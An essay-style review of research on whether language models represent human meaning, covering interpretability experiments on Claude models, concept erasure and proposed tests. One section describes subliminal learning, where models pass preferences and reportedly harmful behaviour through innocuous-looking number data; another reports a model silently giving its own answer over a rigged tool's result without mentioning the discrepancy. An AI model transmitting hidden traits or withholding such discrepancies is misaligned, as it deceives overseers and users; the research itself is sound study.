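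Other evidence comes from translating between models. An embedding model turns a passage of text into a single list of numbers, and two models normally produce unrelated lists for the same passage. In 2025, Jha and colleagues trained a program to convert one model's lists into another's without giving it any passage that both models had processed. Søgaard discusses programs that build dictionaries between languages, and this work extends the idea to models. The conversion can work only if the two models arrange texts in similar ways.

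However, almost all the models in these studies are transformers, and they learned from much of the same web text. They might therefore converge on the structure of that text, including its clichés and gaps, without converging on reality. A test of the broader claim would need models with much less in common.

How much models converge also depends on how one measures it. In the study by Schiekiera and colleagues, a model's correlation with other models was about 0.80 when each noun appeared in a fixed prompt, such as a question about its meaning. It fell to 0.57 when the researchers averaged each noun's activations over 50 natural sentences. A fixed prompt may bring out similarities between models that are weaker in ordinary text, which is what models learn to predict. On average, only about half of a noun's five nearest neighbours in one model were also among its five nearest according to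 the others.

Two further papers from 2025 give reasons for caution. Ciernik and colleagues report that a model's training objective strongly affects whether its similarity to other models holds from one dataset to the next. Braun, Grant and Saxe show mathematically that two simple linear networks can compute the same function with different representations. The theorems on identifiability similarly imply that language models with nearly equal predictions can have different representations.

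Models could also converge with each other without sharing human concepts. In Cappelen and Dever's example, no human concept picks out the cause of early deaths, but every good model could find it and agree perfectly with the others about it.

### Why a match does not show necessity

Models could match people even if prediction doesn't require representing human meaning. People's concepts influence what they write, and models learn from that writing. Any system that tracks which words occur in which contexts should therefore pick up some of the human similarity structure, whether or not that structure helps it predict. This is presumably why word2vec matches human categories so well. A correlation can't show that a model needs this structure, because that would require evidence that the model's loss rises without it.

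A correlation also doesn't show which part of the structure matters for prediction. A correlation of 0.7 leaves about half the variation unexplained, and the model's low loss might come mostly from either the half that matches people or the half that doesn't.

Convergence has a different weakness as evidence of necessity, because the 67 models are only a sample of what a few developers built. If all the good predictors among them share a property, that somewhat supports the mildest version of the hypothesis, which is about the networks that training produces. But it can't rule out an equally good predictor without the property.

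The match improves as the loss falls in several comparisons, including the one with ratings collected by Hong and colleagues, but there is some reason to doubt that it always does. Next-token models matched human typicality judgements less well than simple word vectors did. Concept training improved the match with human ratings but made predictions slightly worse than ordinary training would have. The favourable and unfavourable results all depend on imperfect measures of similarity.

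## Measurements and interventions inside large models

Similarity ratings and brain scans can't show whether a model uses human distinctions to predict text. A probe may also detect a distinction that the model doesn't use, for example because one layer records it in two places and later layers read only one of them. To test for use, researchers have changed the representations of board positions in small networks and, more recently, of concepts in large commercial models.

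### A language that is readable but unused

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found an unused representation of this kind in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a chat model from the company Anthropic. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds directions in the activations that make the model more likely to produce particular words. For each layer, they calculate how a tiny change to an activation h would change the final layer's activations, at the same token and at later ones, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

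J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Combining J with the model's final scoring step gives every word in the vocabulary its own direction in the earlier layer. If an activation points strongly along the "Spanish" direction, the model is disposed to produce "Spanish" at some point, though perhaps not as the next word.

To test whether the model uses the word, the researchers swap it for another. If an activation contains 5 units of "Spanish" and 1 of "French", they change these to 1 and 5 and leave the rest unchanged. In one experiment, they gave the model a Spanish passage with various tasks and made the swap at the question's tokens.

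| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway (it does) | Yes | Yes |

The lens found "Spanish" about equally often in every task, but the swap affected only the first three. Results for eight passages followed the same pattern.

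The model may still have used information about the language in some other form to continue the passage, as Gurnee and colleagues believe. It could have taken that information directly from the passage, where they hadn't changed anything. Alternatively, Spanish words may make other Spanish words more likely, which requires only surface statistics. A failed intervention shows that the output doesn't depend on one particular copy of the information.

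### What Titus requires

Titus's test for understanding, the Functioning Criterion, requires that the meanings of a system's internal states causally explain its behaviour and typically drive it, though meeting this condition may not be enough for understanding. She accepts, for the sake of argument, that the numbers do all the causing and that meanings exert no separate force on them. A system can still meet the criterion if the best explanation of why one state leads to another refers to what the states mean.

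The criterion therefore requires comparing semantic and non-semantic explanations. Titus judged the non-semantic explanation better for every model up to ChatGPT. She thought interventions on internal states were a promising way to challenge this view, but that a study of BERT had not yet provided strong evidence against it.

The word "Spanish" doesn't help explain how Claude continues the passage, so the finding doesn't meet her criterion. The question about authors comes closer, since Hugo is to French roughly what García Márquez is to Spanish. But "French" and "author" also often occur near "Hugo", so word association could explain the new answer. To support the semantic explanation, a change must have an effect that word association wouldn't predict.

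### Sparse autoencoders

The Jacobian lens can find only directions that correspond to words. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that finds its own categories, called features. The method assumes that a model represents each category as a direction in its activations, and that a layer represents far more categories than it has numbers. The directions then have to overlap, but the autoencoder can separate them if only a few categories apply to any given token.

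Researchers first run the language model on a large body of text and record the activation h at one layer for every token. They then train the autoencoder to turn each activation into a much longer list of strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, none of them negative, and to rebuild the activation from that list. Each strength has its own direction dᵢ of length 1, and the rebuilt activation is ĥ = Σ fᵢdᵢ. Training minimises

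‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises strengths above zero, so most of them end up at zero, and λ sets the penalty's weight. To label a feature, someone reads the passages where it is strongest and looks for what they have in common.

Suppose an activation is (3.1, 3.9), λ is 0.1, and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Using the first two directions with strengths of 3.1 and 3.9 rebuilds the activation perfectly, with a total loss of 0.1 × 7 = 0.70. Using only the third with a strength of 5 gives (3, 4), which has a squared error of 0.02 and a total loss of 0.02 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.52. Training minimizes the total loss, so it selects the second description even though it is slightly wrong. The method therefore leaves part of the activation unexplained by design, and the language model may be using that part.

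The best-known feature comes from a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet by Templeton and colleagues, which Beckmann and Queloz (2025) discuss at length in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. The feature activates for the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, in images, and in descriptions such as "the coloured bridge in SF". Its strongest activations occur only for this bridge, though similar bridges activate it weakly. When Anthropic strengthened the feature, the model brought up the bridge whatever the topic. For example, it answered "The Golden Gate Bridge itself" when asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

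A feature that responds to the same bridge in several languages and in pictures doesn't depend on any single word form. The McDonald's answer is weaker evidence, because people preoccupied with a bridge still don't mistake it for food. The answer shows that the feature makes the model talk about the bridge, but not that the model draws the right conclusions about bridges.

A feature's label can also hide a difference between the feature and the human concept that the label names. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for transit infrastructure that responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges, but also to wormholes. Most people would see the connection, but few would include wormholes in the category.

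Beckmann and Queloz list several reasons to doubt that sparse autoencoders find a model's real categories. Features may not work on new kinds of text, people may misread the examples used to interpret them, and some features may be statistical artifacts. An autoencoder may also split one category into several, or fail to activate a general feature when a narrower one applies. They add that researchers are proposing solutions.

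### Chains of intermediate concepts

Better evidence about inferential role comes from questions with an unstated step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal and recall how many legs it has. Gurnee and colleagues found a representation of "spider" in Claude's middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. When they replaced it with the representation of "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

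Across 50 such questions, the swap made the appropriate new answer the most likely one in 70 percent of cases for both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. One possible objection is that the "spider" direction already contains a little of the answer "8". In that case, swapping the animals should work at the same depth in the network as swapping the answers directly, but it worked about 17 percent earlier.

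A model can also use a single concept in several inferences. The researchers swapped one country for another in prompts about its capital, language and continent, and did the same with months, animals and numbers. The model ranked the correct new answer first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words.

Some intermediate concepts are shared across languages. When a Chinese prompt asked for the opposite of "small", the middle layers contained the English words "big" and "bigger" as well as the Chinese answer. Replacing "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". This is harder to explain by associations between neighbouring words, since the intermediate words and the answer were in different languages. It also shows that English words can influence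 the model's Chinese answer, which probably isn't how a monolingual Chinese speaker finds an antonym.

Models also plan words well before they write them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied a couplet whose first line ends "had to grab it". By the end of that line, "rabbit" was already active in Claude Haiku 3.5 as a candidate for the next rhyme. When Gurnee and colleagues changed a planned rhyme in Sonnet 4.5 from "fight" to "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the plan also affected the word before the rhyme. Rhyme depends on sound, but choosing "morning" to go with "light" requires at least good information about which words belong together.

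These experiments used chat models, while the hypothesis is about base models. In one comparison, a user said they had taken 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and their pain was gone. At that point the lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous" in the chat model but "pain", "now" and "feels" in its base version. In related examples, the base model tended to represent such reactions only once it began the reply. Chat training therefore changes what a model represents as well as what it writes, so we can't assume that every concept found in a chat model came from learning to predict text.

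### How much of the activity these words cover

Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of an activation that a few of these word directions can describe. They compare it to the global workspace, which in one neuroscientific theory makes a small selection of information available to many brain processes at once. For most tokens, about 25 word directions were active in the middle layers. Beyond what random directions would explain, they accounted for at most 10 percent of the variance in the activations.

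A part of a representation that accounts for little of its variance can have a large effect on a model's answers. The researchers split the model's representation of a concept into the part that the word directions describe, which accounted for 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and the rest. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping the small part for that of another item moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for a change of the same size to the rest.

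They also removed the ten strongest word directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to produce. With the most extensive removal, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero. Translation, analogies and summaries got much worse, while performance on classifying sentiment and finding answers in a passage barely fell. On ordinary text, the model's top prediction for the next token usually stayed the same.

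The last result is mixed evidence for the hypothesis. Concepts with names matter most when the model has to combine facts in a new way, which is where we would expect meaning to matter. But predicting most tokens doesn't require this, so these concepts contribute little to the typical prediction. On this evidence, Titus's criterion fits the model's answers to two-step questions better than its ordinary predictions. The remaining activity could still represent meaning in a form the lens can't detect.

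### Activations described in sentences

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe activations in full sentences and check each description by rebuilding the activation from it. They start with two copies of the model they are studying. The first takes in an activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second consists only of the layers up to the one where the activation came from. It reads the description and produces a new activation, and training rewards the pair for making it similar to the original. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

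FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale where always producing the mean activation would score 0 and a perfect copy would score 1. They therefore left 20 to 40 percent of the variance unrecovered.

It doesn't follow that 60 to 80 percent of what the models represent is human meaning. Descriptions sometimes quote the original passage, and the second copy can partly recreate the activation by processing the quotation, as the original model did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that quoting doesn't dominate. Activations can also vary a lot in ways that hardly affect the output, so the missing 20 to 40 percent could be crucial or trivial.

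The reward also doesn't favour readable descriptions. Before the main training, the researchers had another model write summaries of what a language model might be "thinking about" in various passages, and trained both copies on these. That step alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. In early experiments without it, some descriptions turned into garbled text even as the score rose, so a pair of networks can evidently develop a code that preserves an activation but means nothing to people.

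The finished descriptions don't seem to contain much hidden code of this kind. Paraphrasing them, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the useful information was in their meaning. This is some of the best evidence that much of a model's activity corresponds to things people can express, even if people would organise them differently.

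Many claims in the descriptions are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more often right than claims about details. Removing true claims lowered the quality of the rebuilt activation more than removing false ones did, though the difference was noisy.

Researchers can edit the description of an activation to test whether the described content affects the model's output. In one experiment, the instructions to Claude Opus 4.6 included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user then asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description of one activation, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the original activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and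 the edit worked better than a random change.

Word association doesn't easily explain why "penalized" would lead to odd numbers, so this looks like the kind of evidence Titus asks for. However, the model always gave odd numbers when there was no reward formula, so the edit may have only weakened the representation of the reward, without making the model treat even numbers as bad. The original behaviour was also fragile, since it changed with small details of the prompt and didn't seem to recur on Anthropic's public service.

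### Whether the methods find only what people can name

Each of these methods favours results that people can understand. The Jacobian lens has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. Sparse autoencoders can find a category that has no name, but a feature with a clear label makes a better example in a paper. Natural language autoencoders learn to write like the readable summaries they started from.

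If a layer had 1,000 categories and 50 of them matched English words, the lens might find all 50, and swapping them might always work. A study could then report dozens of successes and no failures while missing the other 950 categories. The success rate measures how well the method works on the categories it can find, but not how many others there are.

The comparison between the word directions and the rest of a concept's representation is less vulnerable to this problem, because both parts had an equal chance to affect the answer. But the researchers started with human concepts and the task was to name something, so we would expect the part that corresponds to words to do well.

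Another of their experiments doesn't depend on the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the initial embedding of the country's name with a blend of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the blend. From about 38 percent of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country until the proportions reached a threshold, then jumped to the other. The model therefore has a fairly sharp boundary between the two countries, as people do. But the experiment measures only where an activation lies between the two chosen countries, so it would miss any third category that a blend activated.

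Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't make sense of the lens's top words at some tokens. These words could be noise, concepts without one-word names or content they fail to recognise. They haven't measured how often this happens, and a reliable count would help in judging how much non-human semantics a model has. Unnamed activity may still be mundane, since the sparse autoencoder features they examined outside the J-space were mostly about syntax and low-level bookkeeping.

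### A preference for wolves in strings of numbers

A language model can also pick up information that people don't see in a text. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a "teacher" model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The preference transferred only when both models came from the same base model. A peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), reports that broadly harmful behaviour can spread in the same way. According to Nature Asia, the researchers consider the mechanism unclear and the traits they tested simplistic.

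Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied the mechanism in small open models. They told a teacher model to love a particular animal, had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything else. They then trained student models on 10,000 of the remaining examples and asked the students for their favourite animal.

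The students learned through low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap form of training that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and adds a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

Here α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how many independent directions it can have. A 3,000 by 3,000 table of weights has 9 million numbers, but a rank-8 correction to it is built from only 48,000. The preference typically spread best at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

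It also depended on the instructions at the start of the prompt, such as "You are Qwen" (the name of the model) or "You are ChatGPT". With rank 32 and a teacher that loved wolves, the students' answers mentioned wolves this often:

| Instructions during training | Tested as Qwen (%) | Tested as ChatGPT (%) | Tested with none (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4 | 19.9 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT | 0.7 | 95.7 | 13.0 |
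| None | 2.3 | 18.8 | 16.0 |

The normal level differs between tests. At the lowest rank in this comparison, students trained under the name Qwen mentioned wolves in 1 percent of answers when the instructions called them Qwen, 17 percent when the instructions called them ChatGPT, and 11 percent with no instructions. The numbers had therefore produced a strong preference only when the instructions used the same name as in training. In experiments with cats and eagles, applying the correction only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect.

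Nief and colleagues suggest that a student model with limited room to change matches the teacher's digits partly by adopting the teacher's bias. A preference for wolves then helps it predict numbers that, to a person, have nothing to do with wolves. But this is weak evidence for non-human semantics, which would require the model's categories to track what the text is about. The numbers aren't about wolves, and an unrelated model doesn't associate them with wolves. The association seems to come from how one family of models happens to store digits and animals together.

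The result also shows why a property that helps prediction may not be necessary for it. If students trained on all their weights predict the numbers just as well without acquiring the preference, then the preference helped the other students only because their training limited how they could change. This explanation may not apply to every case, because Cloud and colleagues also found the effect using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works.

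### Understanding that works differently

Beckmann and Queloz argue that findings from inside models are evidence of three kinds of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different appearances of the same thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. It understands the state of the world if it connects such concepts into facts and tracks changes. It has principled understanding if it replaces memorised facts with a general method. Their example of the last kind is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later begins to solve new ones, often becoming simpler inside as it does.

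They think a model's understanding is radically different from ours because models have "parallel mechanisms", or several routes to an answer operating side by side. They expect some features to match no human concept, because training rewards any distinction that improves prediction. They also claim that a model will never learn a distinction that doesn't improve prediction. This seems too strong, because a model can acquire one as a side effect of learning something else.

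A case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows two such routes in arithmetic. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a problem whose answer was 491 and required it to use a calculation tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. A feature for "ends with 91" had become active while the model was reading the problem, and it outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. People wouldn't normally think of a result by its last two digits, though they could describe it that way.

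Other calculations look more familiar. When Opus 4.5 processed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Gurnee and colleagues found that 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in that order from earlier to later layers. A model can thus contain both steps like those in a school exercise and categories that nobody teaches.

The clearest evidence that the routes are separate comes from an experiment on line length. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages with line breaks at a regular width. When they asked how many characters were in a line, number words appeared in the J-space and Claude answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65. But when Claude was only continuing the passage, the number words were absent, and the same replacement didn't change where it broke the line.

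If the model had a single representation of the line's length, changing it should have affected both the answer and the line break. Human skills can be separate in a similar way. Someone writing by hand stops near the margin without counting letters, and could misjudge how many there were without writing any differently.

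## Experiments that would test necessity directly

Swapping concepts inside Claude shows what one trained network relies on. To test necessity, researchers have to do their best to train networks that predict well without human-like meaning, then measure the loss those networks reach. Researchers have already run parts of the four experiments below, usually to answer a different question.

### Remove the information, then retrain

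In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues deleted a property from the activations of the model BERT to measure how much the model uses it. They trained a linear probe to read the property from the activations, erased the directions the probe had used, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label, then had BERT predict words from the remaining activations.

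BERT normally filled in 57 percent of hidden words correctly. After losing information about broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, it got 33 percent. Deleting the same number of random directions instead left it at 55 percent, so most of the damage was specific to parts of speech. As a second control, the researchers gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its last step, which restored its accuracy. By contrast, erasing information about whether a word began a phrase lowered BERT's accuracy by less than one percentage point, even though a probe could tell this correctly 86 percent of the time.

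The random control can change the conclusion. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment on words that BERT could see. Erasing grammatical relations by the original method cut accuracy from 94 to 9 percent, but the matching random deletion cut it to 5 percent, so the drop was not evidence that BERT used grammar. Two gentler methods cut accuracy to 79 and 87 percent, while their random controls hardly changed it.

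One of the gentler methods comes from *LEACE* (2023). It relies on a theorem that no linear probe can beat guessing if the average activation is the same for every label. The method makes the smallest change to the activations that achieves this:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − x̄)

Here x is an activation and x̄ the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions correlated with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The change is small enough to apply at every layer in turn. The results for parts of speech, in bits per byte of text, include these:

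| Model | Intact | Random directions removed | Part of speech removed | Word frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

After the removal of part-of-speech information, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than a list of word frequencies, which ignores context. The lost information can't explain all of that decline, because the list has even less information about the sentence and still does better. The later layers probably also received activations unlike any in training and processed them poorly. The rise in loss therefore combines the value of the information with the damage done by removing it from a network trained to use it.

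Retraining helps distinguish information a model needs from information it merely uses. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.00 bits per token (the numbers are invented). Removing some human-semantic information raises the loss to 3.40, while removing a random subspace of equal size raises it to 3.05. About 0.35 bits of the increase is specific to the information, so the model was using it. The researchers then train the model further while still removing the information, and the loss falls to 3.02, which means the model can predict almost as well without it.

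Whether 0.02 bits is small enough depends on the margin. If 3.00 bits is the lowest loss the class can reach, the retrained model is a counterexample at a margin of 0.05 bits but not at 0.01. The original model should get the same amount of extra training. If that lowers its loss to 2.98, the removal raised the loss by 0.04 bits, not 0.02.

The researchers would have to refit the removal throughout training, because the property can reappear along new directions as the weights change. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) found that models recover supposedly erased knowledge through further training, partly because earlier methods had left it in the token embeddings. Editing the embeddings as well reduced the accuracy that models regained by up to half, but they still regained much of it.

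If the hypothesis is right, the loss will stay outside the margin however long the retraining lasts. If surface statistics suffice, the loss should recover as long as the removal leaves information about wording intact. If the non-human view is right, the loss should also recover, but the retrained model's predictions should still be stable when someone rewords a text, because the model represents the content in other categories.

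The main confound is that a word's identity reveals much of its meaning. If a network encodes that the last token was "dog", it also encodes that the text mentions an animal, so fully erasing the distinction between animals and other things would mean erasing the word. A linear method avoids this only by leaving some of the information in place. A better experiment would remove information that no single word determines. "Nadia dropped the glass and caught the plate" and "Nadia dropped the plate and caught the glass" contain the same words, but the glass is in danger only in the first. LEACE also works with continuous labels, so researchers could erase human ratings in the same way, though using ratings of single words would reintroduce the confound.

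*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) adds two useful checks after erasing grammatical information from translation models. The study probed for that information again and tested whether the activations still supported translating content words one at a time, which needs no grammar. Performance on this word translation fell only slightly. The new probes were linear, however, so a more flexible probe might still have found grammatical information.

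### Search for a good predictor without human-like similarities

To look for a counterexample, researchers could train models of equal size on the same text but add a penalty to the loss of some of them:

total = prediction loss + μ × agreement with human judgements

Experimenters would raise the penalty weight μ as far as possible while keeping the prediction loss within the margin. They would train a control group of models with the same penalty but shuffle the human judgements among the words, so that any general harm from the procedure would affect both groups.

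Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, did something close to this with brain scans. They took BERT, GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and trained each a little further on stories that people had read in a scanner. A small added network learned to predict the readers' brain activity from the model's activations. Gradient reversal then adjusted the model to make this network's predictions worse, while ordinary training maintained the model's ability to predict text. Control models got the same training with the scans in the wrong order.

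Merlin and Toneva compared a pair of models only if the two predicted text about equally well and the altered one predicted brain activity significantly worse. BERT pairs met both conditions for six of the eight people whose brains were scanned as they read a chapter of *Harry Potter*. The altered models then did worse overall on more than 200 sets of linguistic tests. The evidence from GPT-2 was weaker. Its difference narrowly missed significance on the chapter, and its results on a set of radio stories were inconsistent because the removal had worked less well.

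Merlin and Toneva conclude that resembling the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. Their experiment is evidence against its being necessary for prediction, since the altered models predicted text about as well as the controls. But the result falls well short of showing that a model can predict text without representing meaning. They measured prediction only on held-out parts of the same few stories, where a significance test could easily miss a difference of a few hundredths of a bit. The altered models had evidently lost something, which might have worsened their predictions on a wider range of text. And because brain activity reflects more than meaning, the altered models may still have represented meaning.

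A model can satisfy a badly chosen penalty without losing any information. Suppose a layer represents "glass" as (1, 0.2) and "cup" as (1, −0.2), which gives them a cosine of 0.92. If the model multiplies the second number in each vector by 10, the cosine drops to −0.60. The next layer can divide that number by 10, so the predictions stay identical even though the similarities no longer resemble human ones.

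The penalty should therefore depend on whether human judgements can still be recovered from the activations, as it does with gradient reversal. That technique has its own weakness. Elazar and colleagues cite an earlier finding that it leaves some of the information behind, presumably because the model only has to defeat the particular probe it is training against. Several precautions would help:

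- Train many probes during the penalty, some of them nonlinear, and restart them often.
- Apply the penalty to all layers together, so that the information can't move to a layer nobody is watching.
- Afterwards, train new and stronger probes on judgements about words that the penalty never used.
- If a probe still succeeds, intervene on what it found to see whether the model uses it.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) presents a less precise method, which keeps only some dimensions of the activations. Keeping fewer dimensions makes a concept harder to recover, but presumably removes other information too.

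The search might succeed, because Nielsen and colleagues' theorem allows nearly equal predictions with very different representations, and *Exploring new ways* (2023) produced highly dissimilar image classifiers by penalising each new network for resembling the previous ones. The size of the starting weights may matter. According to *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), simple linear networks that start from small random weights end up with nearly identical similarity tables, while those that start from large ones can learn the same task with different tables. If only large starting weights gave a counterexample in language models, the hypothesis would fail for language models of the size tested in general but could still hold for those that ordinary training produces.

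The hypothesis predicts that any model whose similarities stop matching human ones will have a loss outside the margin. The non-human view predicts that some models will stop matching human similarities, stay within the margin, and still group texts consistently by content. The surface view is harder to test because human similarities overlap heavily with patterns of word use, and destroying those patterns should hurt prediction on any view. The penalty should therefore apply only to the part of human judgements that simple word vectors fail to predict. If surface statistics suffice, removing that part from the model should not raise its loss.

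Failing to find a counterexample would be weaker evidence than finding one, since the optimisation might have failed. The design is also a better test of similarity structure than of inferential role. If a penalised model predicts what happens after a glass breaks as well as the other models do, it must somehow encode that the glass broke, whatever its similarity table looks like.

### Train on text without meaning

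Researchers can also change the training text instead of the network. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 125 million parameters to fill in missing words in text from books and Wikipedia, after shuffling every sentence so that no word stayed in its original place. For another version of the corpus, they drew words at random according to their frequency, so the words in each sentence were unrelated. They then trained the models a little further on ordinary language tasks with normal word order.

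| Accuracy (%) | Normal text | Shuffled sentences | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 86.1 | 82.6 | 71.9 |
| Does a passage answer a question? | 92.5 | 89.1 | 66.9 |
| Do two sentences with similar words mean the same? | 94.5 | 89.7 | 58.6 |

Across the tasks scored by accuracy, shuffling lowered the average score by only 3.3 points, and shuffling runs of four words lowered it by 1.3. Even on the last task in the table, which its designers meant to require word order, the score fell by less than 5 points.

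Sinha and colleagues suggest that the tasks may be too easy, or that understanding may depend less on sentence structure than on the structure of the world, which a reader can largely infer from which words occur together. Neither explanation gives much support to the surface view, because shuffling doesn't remove all the meaning. A reader can still get a fair idea of what happened from "Broke glass the dropped Nadia." The models could also learn word order from the later training. And since the researchers compared accuracy on tasks instead of loss on normal text, the experiment doesn't show how well a model trained on shuffled sentences could predict the next word.

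Testing this directly requires the network to process normal text while keeping what it learned from meaningless text. In *Learning Music Helps You Read*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) trained recurrent networks on various sequences, froze them, and then trained only the word embeddings on Spanish.

| Training before Spanish | Perplexity on Spanish | Loss (bits per word) |
|---|---|---|
| Random Spanish words at natural frequencies | 493 | 8.95 |
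| Piano music | 256 | 8.00 |
| Nested pairs of matching symbols | 171 | 7.42 |
| Java code without comments | 139 | 7.12 |

The paired symbols have no meaning, yet training on them first reduced prediction error by 1.5 bits per word compared with training on random words. Pairs that crossed each other helped just as much as pairs that nested. A network can evidently learn a good part of what prediction requires, such as tracking which earlier item a later one belongs with, from meaningless sequences. Java is a less clear case because programs have a kind of meaning.

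Later work has extended this to transformers. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) briefly trained models with 160 million parameters on artificial sequences before normal training. When the normal text was clean, their perplexity at predicting a passage's last word was 405 without this step, 358 after training on matching brackets, and 338 after training on sequences generated by a recurrent network. With 10 or 30 percent noise in the text, the brackets made the result slightly worse, while the other sequences still helped. *Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026) found a benefit from music and cites evidence that the attention weights, which control how a model draws on earlier tokens, transfer best. However, these networks were then trained on real text, so they may represent as much meaning as any other language model.

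In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 from scratch on versions of English that kept the content but followed rules no human language uses. GPT-2 learned these versions less well than English. If such a change is reversible, the altered text contains as much information as the original, and a perfect predictor would have the same total loss on both. Any difference in loss therefore comes from the network's difficulty with the form, and a high loss on the altered text doesn't show that the text has lost its meaning.

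A better corpus for this question would preserve word statistics much more closely. Researchers could generate text in which each word depends only on the previous four, with the same probabilities as in real writing. The phrases would look normal, but no story would last for more than a few words. They would train one network on this text and another of the same size on real text, then freeze everything except the embeddings and train those on new real text. If the surface view is right, the difference in loss should be small, at least if the relevant statistics are this short-range. If either the hypothesis or the non-human view is right, the difference should be large, because the generated text contains nothing for either kind of meaning to track.

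The results could be biased in either direction. Embeddings that adapt to real text will learn some of its similarity structure, which would make meaning seem less important than it is. The frozen network would also not have been trained on long-range features such as genre or spelling conventions, so part of its extra loss would be unrelated to meaning.

### Follow agreement past human performance

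The remaining design does not change how models are trained. Researchers would take one family of base models, with many sizes and checkpoints but the same training text, and plot agreement with people against loss. If the hypothesis is right, agreement should keep rising as loss falls, towards the level at which people agree with each other. If models rely on surface statistics, agreement should level off at the level word use alone can explain. If they develop a non-human semantics, agreement should eventually fall, most likely after the models have become better than people at predicting text.

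An undated essay, *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, gives a reason to plot different concepts separately. It suggests that even very advanced systems may keep our concept of a dog, because there may be no better way to pick out dogs than by the features people use. But people have replaced their theoretical concepts in physics several times since the ancient Greeks, and a better predictor might replace them again.

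Even small models beat people at the guessing game run by Shlegeris and colleagues, so most of the models that researchers compare with people probably predict text better than people do. Results for these models conflict, and they depend heavily on how researchers define "agreement".

Reading times show the clearest reversal. People spend longer on words they don't expect, so researchers can test how well a word's improbability under a model predicts the time people spend on it. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* shows that the fit first improves as models get better at predicting text, then gets worse. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) cites evidence that the decline begins after about 2 billion words of training. The favoured explanation is that models retain more than readers do. For example, a model gives "Tupelo"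 a high probability after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", while many readers don't know the city. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) notes that the reversal persists when researchers keep the test passages out of the training text, so memorising those passages can't explain it. A model can predict Elvis's birthplace without representing "born" differently from readers, so the reversal is evidence that models have more knowledge than readers, but hardly any evidence that their concepts are different.

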